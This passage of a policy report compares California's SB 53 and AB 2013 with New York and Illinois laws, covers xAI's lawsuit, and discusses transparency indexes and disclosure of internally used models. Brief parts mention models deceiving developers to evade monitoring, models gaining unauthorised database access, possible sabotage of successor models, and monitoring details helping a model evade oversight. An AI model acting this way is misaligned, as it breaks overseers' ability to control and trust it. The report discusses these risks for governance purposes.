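| Release | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
| Audit | Independent, every year from 2026 | None; developer states how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
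| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers on risk | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in compute, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The limit in SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. But the attorney general can seek the SB 53 penalty without showing that anyone was harmed, which makes it easier to use. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones can't be fined under it for neglecting their shorter list of duties.

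Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the week of the final votes, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They also made assessments of internal use confidential, which an earlier draft would have published, and dropped annual audits that were to begin in 2030. The committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, explained that the audits were to start late because the AI auditing industry was still too young to meet the demand. The committee described the amended bill as "very light-touch". Anthropic supported it, while several technology trade groups still opposed it or asked for more changes.

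### One model's progress through SB 53

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and finds in its own tests that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

The company will already have published its framework, which explains how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside assessors and how it guards unreleased weights. The company does not have to tell the state that it has begun training. Once staff are using the model internally, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not know at this stage that the model exists.

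The company must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases the model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The public may therefore not learn of the weapons test until the day of release. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not include the right that SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to see it on request. The report need not cover the compute used in training or the training data, which AB 2013 covers.

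The poor test result does not bar the release. It matters legally only if the company's framework contains a promise about such results, such as a promise not to release a model of this kind without a particular safeguard. If the company broke that promise and released the model anyway, the attorney general could sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can also change the framework. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not require it to wait after the change before releasing the model.

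SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the attorney general within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also requires reports of harm from a catastrophic risk, and of a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It requires a report before any harm occurs only when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

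For most of the model's life, then, officials know little more than what the company publishes on its website. The main exception is the summaries they receive about internal use. These could be valuable because some of the worst risks may appear before release, but SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect the model or repeat a test.

### Standards that developers write for themselves

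When discussing the EU's code of practice, Yoshua Bengio, who led the international expert group, argued that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". That objection applies more strongly to SB 53. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could therefore comply with a framework that treats almost nothing as dangerous.

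AI companies' voluntary practice before SB 53 gives some reason for concern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index predates the law, so it cannot show whether a legal duty improves on voluntary practice.

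Defenders of the law reply that the companies have most of the relevant expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that developers should design their own methods while government bodies verify what they say, because AI changes too quickly for the state to be sure of choosing the right methods. SB 53 also makes companies' published safety plans legally binding. Before 2026, a company that ignored its plan risked mainly embarrassment, but now it also risks a penalty. It can also be penalized for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

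This is a real gain, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the plan vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. SB 1047 also let developers write their own plans, but it required objective, checkable commitments and let a court compare them with those of other companies. SB 53 sets no such standard. According to its findings, safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but the law does not require them to take it. Pressure to promise more has to come mainly from people who read and compare the plans.

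### New York's amendments and Illinois's audits

New York made the same change in a single bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed this ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the amended act as adopting California's "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish their frameworks and report incidents to state officials. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds the scope of the two laws largely identical.

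Some differences remain. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's final act also lacks the whistleblower protections that an early version included. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because such rules are cheap and effective. An early version also required outside evaluation, but the legislature removed that requirement after fierce opposition.

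Illinois kept that requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other American state requires this. The act otherwise resembles its predecessors, though it is stricter on some points. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary for government suppliers, lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027.

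The law firm Cooley's alert *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. They should make it harder for a company to claim safety work it has not done, and such claims are the main thing that readers of a published framework cannot check. But a compliance audit does not show that the model is safe. If a framework sets a high threshold for danger, an auditor can confirm that the company applied it correctly but does not lower it. The auditor also works for the company it audits, a conflict of interest that made pollution audits less truthful.

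Illinois's law may affect safety practices outside the state, because developers would find it hard to run a separate safety programme for Illinois. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws' shared template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Trump administration would prefer a federal law that overrides the state laws.

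CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, voluntary commitments and the EU's code, and found four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS calls these shared duties a "minimum common denominator". None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's shutdown duty. CSIS treats the states as laboratories in which the heavier proposals failed and the modest ones became law. That is a fair account of the politics, but a bill's passage shows what legislators and companies will accept and gives little evidence of how much it reduces the risk.

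### SB 53's first year

The number of models that SB 53 covers is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This is probably an undercount, since developers don't have to publish how much compute they use and outsiders have to guess. The state's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It can only advise, because legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope.

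The public also has no official count of incidents in 2026. Individual reports are exempt from the public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until January 2027. That summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so it may show how many incidents occurred but not which companies were involved. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time.

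In a report published in November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They are hardly detached judges, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the one that proposed "trust but verify". But they also identify serious gaps. They argue that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and that it must ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much faster. Several basic questions are still open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should decide which incident reports to deal with first.

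The need for better incident reports is the most pressing of these. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 probably does not require companies to report such an intrusion if it injures nobody, causes limited damage and does not involve deceiving the developer. The state's first summary could therefore list very few incidents, even though the risks became much more concrete that year.

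## California's training-data law and xAI's lawsuit against it

SB 53 leaves training data to an earlier California law, AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to publish a summary of their training data. Three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI, argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. But the summaries other developers have posted are so general that they seem unlikely to reveal many secrets.

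### Twelve topics and an undefined level of detail

AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets and lists twelve topics that the summary must cover. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces them. In plainer words, they are:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
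3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
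10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer could arguably address the copyright topic by answering "yes". The statute doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs. The attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

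Some of this vagueness was a compromise. The bill originally would have required "a description" of the data, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Opponents complained about trade secrets and technical feasibility, so a committee changed the wording to "a high-level summary". The Senate version then let developers give the number of data points as a range.

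As Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), AB 2013 covers free and paid systems released to Californians since 1 January 2022, and applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies one. Unlike SB 53, it has no size threshold, and it makes no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

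A developer must post the summary before it releases a system, and again before any substantial update. An update is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and this includes retraining and fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller set of data). Developers retrain their models often, so they should have to post summaries often, though a summary that is general enough may never need new wording.

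AB 2013 has no penalties of its own and names no agency to enforce it. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Private parties can also sue, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, as Shen and colleagues point out. An author whose book a developer copied was probably harmed by the copying rather than by the missing summary. Even if she could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, she could win only an injunction or restitution, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

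### What the posted summaries reveal

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all posted disclosures about their training data. OpenAI's short document divides its sources into publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI published it "as a precaution", according to the company's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and says it reveals no trade secrets. Anthropic's summary is the fullest of the three that Shen and colleagues examined, which did not include xAI's. It tries to cover all the required topics and gives some detail on how the company acquired and processed its data.

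The companies are also vague about personal and copyrighted material. OpenAI says that users can opt out of having their data used and that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its data, which implies that some remains. Google is more direct and admits that some of its datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information. It says the data may also include copyrighted material, which it uses under licence "or pursuant to law", a phrase that would cover any unlicensed copying Google believes to be legal.

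ChatGPT users can learn from OpenAI's disclosure that their conversations may become training data, that they can opt out, and that the company began collecting data around 2018. Popular AI suggests that an illustrator who suspects xAI trained Grok on her drawings might learn of a source and a collection period to investigate, though the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

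The summaries are much less useful for comparing products, which was one of the law's original purposes. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data an AI product had used. But OpenAI groups the data for its systems together, and Google's single statement covers services from Search and YouTube to Gemini. A buyer cannot use these documents to choose between two OpenAI models or to tell which Google product was trained on personal data.

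### What each purpose would require

Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's aims and its demands a "specification gap". To measure it, they divide data transparency into two levels. Level 1 consists of documents about the data. These can describe the datasets themselves (1a) or the supply chain behind them, including collection, licences and the people who labelled the data (1b). Level 2 gives outsiders access to the data in one of three forms:

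- Membership access (2a) means that someone can submit a document, such as a web page or a book, and receive a yes or no answer about whether the training data include it.
- Subset access (2b) provides part of the data, or samples of it.
- Full access (2c) provides all the data for one or more stages of development.

They then work out the least disclosure that would serve each purpose. The table gives their main results and compares them with AB 2013.

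| Purpose | Least disclosure needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a model's data include personal information | Documents on the data and their collection (1a, 1b) | Yes, in outline |
| Learn whether the data include your own name or likeness | Membership access (2a) | No |
| See what the developer did to improve data quality | Documents on processing and collection (1a, 1b) | Yes, in outline |
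| Judge whether the data represent the population | A large random sample or all the data (2b, 2c) | No |
| Learn whether a developer used a particular copyrighted work | Membership access (2a) | No |
| Check compliance with licences | Documents on licensing (1b) | Only whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Learn whether the data contain particular test questions | Membership access (2a) | No |
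| Learn how the developer's data workers were paid | Documents on data workers (1b) | No |

AB 2013 therefore helps people with general questions about a system, but not people with questions about themselves or their own work. Authors and private individuals would most need membership access, which would let them check whether particular data was used in training. When Shen and colleagues wrote, they knew of no law that required it.

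Even full access to the training data would not achieve some of the law's aims. Supporters hoped disclosure would help reduce bias, but a model may behave badly even if its data is representative, and a developer may be able to offset unrepresentative data by giving extra weight to under-represented groups during training. If the courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an author who proves that a developer used her book will still have no claim.

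### Why a summary is hard to check

Suppose a novelist reads that a developer trained a model on "publicly available data" and wants to know whether the data included her book. She gives the model the opening of a chapter and asks it to continue. If the continuation doesn't match her book, she has learned little, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request. Even researchers who try to extract training data recover only some of it.

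Even if the model continues the chapter word for word, it may have learned the passage from a review or a fan site that quoted it. Ken Liu, a co-author of the paper by Shen and colleagues, showed with others in 2025 that a model can complete a passage word for word even if the passage was absent from its training data, by joining fragments it learned elsewhere. She could also try a statistical test, which compares the probability the model assigns to her text with the probability it assigns to text that was not in its training data. Such tests can help to confirm that a developer used a known document, but they cannot show that its list of sources is complete, because nobody knows which other documents to test for.

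Other entries in a summary cannot be tested this way. Questioning a chatbot will not establish how many data points its developer used, or whether people consented to the use of their data. Even inspectors with access to the data will miss paraphrases and translations of a text if they search for its exact wording. Shen and colleagues suggest research on better methods, such as planting unique phrases in a text before publication so that its owner can later check a model for them. A developer could also make a cryptographic commitment to a dataset before training, then prove that it used nothing else.

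A copyright case involving Meta illustrates how far an outsider may have to go to check a company's disclosures about its training data. Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told the company's lawyer in September 2026 that this number "seems rather fanciful to me". The list came under scrutiny because opposing lawyers had a reason to examine it and a judge to complain to, neither of which the reader of an AB 2013 summary has.

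### The precedent of food labels

Campaigners for data transparency often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt but discouraging. American regulators have in effect left the accuracy of food labels to the manufacturers. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture stopped checking labels this way. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue over such labels, though competitors do. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over Coca-Cola's pomegranate claims while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims.

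AB 2013 has weaker foundations than food labelling. Food agencies employ many scientists, but California has few officials who understand AI. The law also sets no standard form for disclosures, whereas the EU gives developers a template. California's earlier privacy disclosures had no standard form either, and critics called them "functionally useless".

Developers also have a good reason to disclose as little as possible, because a frank summary could supply evidence for a copyright or privacy suit, in which the damages might far exceed $2,500. According to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*, two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind Grok, xAI's model, of training it on pirated books. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally break the disclosure law rather than expose itself to such claims.

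Companies can also make their disclosures less useful by reporting too much. After the United States made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more of them reported it as an ingredient, since they were unlikely to be penalized for over-reporting. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material is similar. It is probably true of every large model, so it doesn't help a customer who objects to the practice find an alternative.

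Shen and colleagues wrote just after the summaries appeared, so they could not measure later effects on the companies. But they found that none of the summaries gave enough information to protect personal data or copyright, or to change training practices. They recommend that each disclosure law have one clear purpose, a common format and an agency with the money to enforce it. Since few consumers will read the disclosures, they also recommend writing them for journalists, academics and campaigners who can interpret them for everyone else.

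### xAI's constitutional claims

xAI has a quite different complaint, which is that the law could force it to reveal too much. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Information is a trade secret if it has value because rivals do not know it and its owner has tried to keep it that way. xAI claims secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods of cleaning them. A developer of a legal chatbot, for example, might gain an advantage by using a less obvious source of court decisions, and would lose it if competitors found out.

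xAI makes this argument in two forms. The bolder one is that publication destroys a secret completely, so the law amounts to an outright seizure. Alternatively, xAI asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the company's reasonable expectations and the purpose of the law. xAI began work in early 2023, before legislators had introduced AB 2013, and says it expected the usual protection for its secrets. It also argues that consumers care about a model's performance, which it already reports, and that only competitors would benefit from a list of datasets.

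Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a general summary would reveal a trade secret. If xAI had invented an unusually good rule for filtering data, for example, it could say that it filters its data without giving the rule. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won the outright-seizure argument over a trade secret. He also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected a new industry to stay unregulated, since California already requires disclosures about products ranging from cookware to pesticides. xAI has a stronger argument about older models. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, but a company cannot now withdraw from a market it entered in 2023.

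xAI's second claim concerns freedom of speech, which in American law includes the freedom to say nothing. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the strictest constitutional test to a state law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. xAI wants the same treatment for AB 2013. It adds that the exemptions for security and defence favour some viewpoints over others, and that the legislature wanted to expose "bias" in order to influence what models say. Sokhansanj finds the point about exemptions weak, and observes that the statute does not ask developers to report on bias.

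xAI also calls the law too vague to obey. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and it refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could cover much more. xAI argues that a developer cannot tell whether its summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI needed to show that it was likely to win, and Bernal decided that it had not. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that xAI had not shown that the law required it to disclose protected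 secrets.

The result on free speech depended on which test applied. Strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. Under the most lenient test, courts uphold some compelled statements if they are factual and uncontroversial and the duty to make them is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 met this test, but the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. He therefore chose the intermediate test for commercial speech from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

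Bernal classed the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing between AI models. According to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, he saw nothing political about a customer wanting to know, for instance, whether a model had been trained on medical data. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such facts. But he accepted that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use, or that the law is broader than necessary. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point but was not yet likely to.

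The judge was less receptive to the vagueness claim. He reasoned that the twelve topics made the phrase "high-level summary" reasonably clear, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He put off deciding the difference between "training" and "development" until the court had evidence of how the industry uses those terms.

Bernal decided only that xAI had not earned emergency relief. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he did not decide that the law was constitutional. The title of Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* therefore overstates the outcome.

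### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that California had shown no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might prove later. California replied that the summaries are factual product information, which help people to compare systems and to judge where their biases and limits might come from. It also said that xAI had yet to identify a specific secret that it would have to publish. xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

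Several outside groups support the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) covers a brief in which a group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has already seen the questions in a test. These are good reasons to want information about training data, but most of these concerns can't be addressed without more detail than AB 2013 provides.

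The court heard argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI (2026) had already argued, in a brief to the Supreme Court in another case, that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has no limiting principle. The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the proceedings before him, but developers must still comply with AB 2013.

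Sokhansanj warns that some of xAI's arguments, if accepted, would also cast doubt on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act would better withstand a trade-secret claim, because they concern large-scale loss of life and let companies withhold trade secrets. Those features would not defeat a free-speech claim, however, because a company that redacts part of a report must still publish the rest.

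### The choice between general and detailed summaries

California's best answer to the trade-secret claim is that the law requires very little disclosure. If the attorney general accepts a summary as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to explain why publishing a similar one would ruin it. But a summary too general to help rivals may not help customers much either. That would make it harder for the state to show, as the intermediate test requires, that the law directly advances a substantial interest. If the state required exact sources and quantities, it could point to a clearer public benefit, but xAI would have a stronger claim that it was losing property and that the law went further than necessary.

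The state has some room between these extremes, because a fact can matter to the public without being worth much to a competitor, such as whether a chatbot learns from its users' private conversations. But the identity of an unusual data supplier may be worth a great deal to a rival and very little to most users. AB 2013 treats both kinds of fact the same way and gives developers no way to mark anything as confidential.

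SB 53 avoids part of the problem by allowing redactions, but it lets companies decide first what to hide. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy some of the public interest with less harm to the developer. Membership access could be another compromise, since an author could find out whether her book was in the training data without the developer publishing the full list of sources. A competitor could still reconstruct much of that list by asking about thousands of likely documents, so the developer or a regulator would have to limit who could ask and how often.

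## What developers disclose, and whether disclosure changes their conduct

California's disclosure laws are too recent to show whether they make AI companies behave better. There is more evidence about what the companies publish voluntarily. They reveal little about their training data and compute, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has changed a model since publishing its safety results. The best evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct comes from other industries.

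### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since 2023 ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model). They check what each developer discloses about its flagship model against 100 indicators and award a point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release.

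The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies, which averaged 40 points out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The rise in 2024 came after the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, and some of the reports contained facts that the companies had never made public. Public scoring can therefore change what companies publish, at least for a while.

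Companies have disclosed little about training data and compute from the start. In 2023 they earned only 20 per cent of the available points on data and 17 per cent on compute. In 2025 these were still among the subjects they were most secretive about, along with how people use the models and what effects the models have. The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

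A regulator can use an index of published documents to see which facts companies volunteer and which they will probably disclose only if a law requires it. The index cannot show whether the documents are true or whether the models are safe. A developer can earn points by honestly describing poor practices, while a careful developer that publishes nothing earns none, so IBM's score is not evidence that its models are less dangerous than xAI's.

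### Changes after release

A safety report also loses its value if the company later changes the system without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied whether outsiders could detect such changes. A company can retrain the weights, but it can also alter a safety filter, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or the rules for choosing which model answers a question. Any of these may change the answers people get while the product's name stays the same.

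Abraham and Bucknall examined whether companies publish enough for anyone to notice a silent update. They did not count the updates themselves, since outsiders cannot see most of them. They studied nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models, such as Amazon's Bedrock. They checked the developers' public documents and interfaces against 29 questions, such as whether a customer can choose an exact version that will not change. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Where a page had changed or had too little information, they consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier.

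The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A list of the exact version behind each general name | 2 |
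| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the version in use is the one tested | 0 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety work, but it is difficult to connect that work to the product. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for systems it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can select dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to solving the problem because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 names a fixed version. However, some of the scores for dangerous abilities in that report are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

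A developer can also replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. It documented them, so they were not silent updates by the paper's definition, but a safety test of "deepseek-chat" from the start of that period would apply to a different model from the one customers had at the end. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service for developers does not have.

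Better records are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a new code. An evaluator who writes down the code can later check that the same version is still in use.

Outsiders could try to fill the gaps with their own tests, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid or could discourage this. Cohere had one of the highest scores for disclosure, yet its terms prohibit benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

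They also propose three triggers to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change":

- **Capability.** If a model's benchmark scores move beyond a set limit, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a new dangerous ability, the company evaluates it again in full.
- **Drift.** If its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount, the company updates its documents.
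- **Component.** If the company changes a part of the system, such as a filter, a tool or the standing instructions, it records and discloses the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has edited a filter. But it could produce so many notices about trivial edits that readers might miss an important one. The other two triggers require someone to test the model before and after a change, so in practice they are testing rules as much as disclosure rules. A company could also tune its model to behave consistently on the known test prompts while its behavior changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem.

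### Models that developers use internally

Disclosure rules tied to public release do not cover internal deployment, and this gap matters more now that developers use their models to write code, generate training data and run experiments for the next generation. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two disclosures from leading developers in a single week of September 2026 described AI increasingly building its next version. Anthropic used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's own development, and reported that staff who used it became four times as productive on average. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but chose to publish detailed test results, which a law that applied only at public release would not have required.

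SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both cover internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies which facts to disclose. The paper defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the company's core systems. The definition includes models that are also sold to the public, since a model can do sensitive work inside the company while customers use it for something else. The table gives some of the paper's suggested questions, which fall into four categories.

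| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; its scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing that runs on such models |
| Usage | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether staff have tried to make it deceive the monitors |
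| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how staff would respond to worrying behaviour |

The usage questions seem the most valuable, because developers cannot answer them in a safety framework written before a model exists. People have a chance to catch a model that sabotages its successor if they review nearly every change to the training process, but could easily miss it if they review only one in a hundred.

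Publishing everything would carry risks, however. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a model with aims of its own, evade it. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own research, in which case disclosure would have changed conduct for the worse. They recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators or trusted outsiders.

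In October 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers report whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The group wanted federal officials to see more clearly how each model may speed up development of the next. The proposal came while a government task force under Jay Clayton was shaping relations with AI developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

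Americans for Responsible Innovation had already set out a detailed version in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which borrows from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated their research. Each report would give auditable figures, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the results that a person had examined. A company's own estimate of how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done would only supplement these figures. The public would see summaries of safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish a combined report every year.

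Even the figures for computing power would need careful definitions. If an engineer starts an experiment and an AI runs it for three days, a company might prefer to count it as human-directed work. The proposal leaves these definitions to the regulator.

It deals more directly with a weakness of AB 2013 that Shen and colleagues observed, which is that a frank summary can supply evidence for a lawsuit. The regulator would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but could penalise a knowingly false one. That seems a reasonable compromise, although developers could still be liable under other laws.

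### Evidence from other industries

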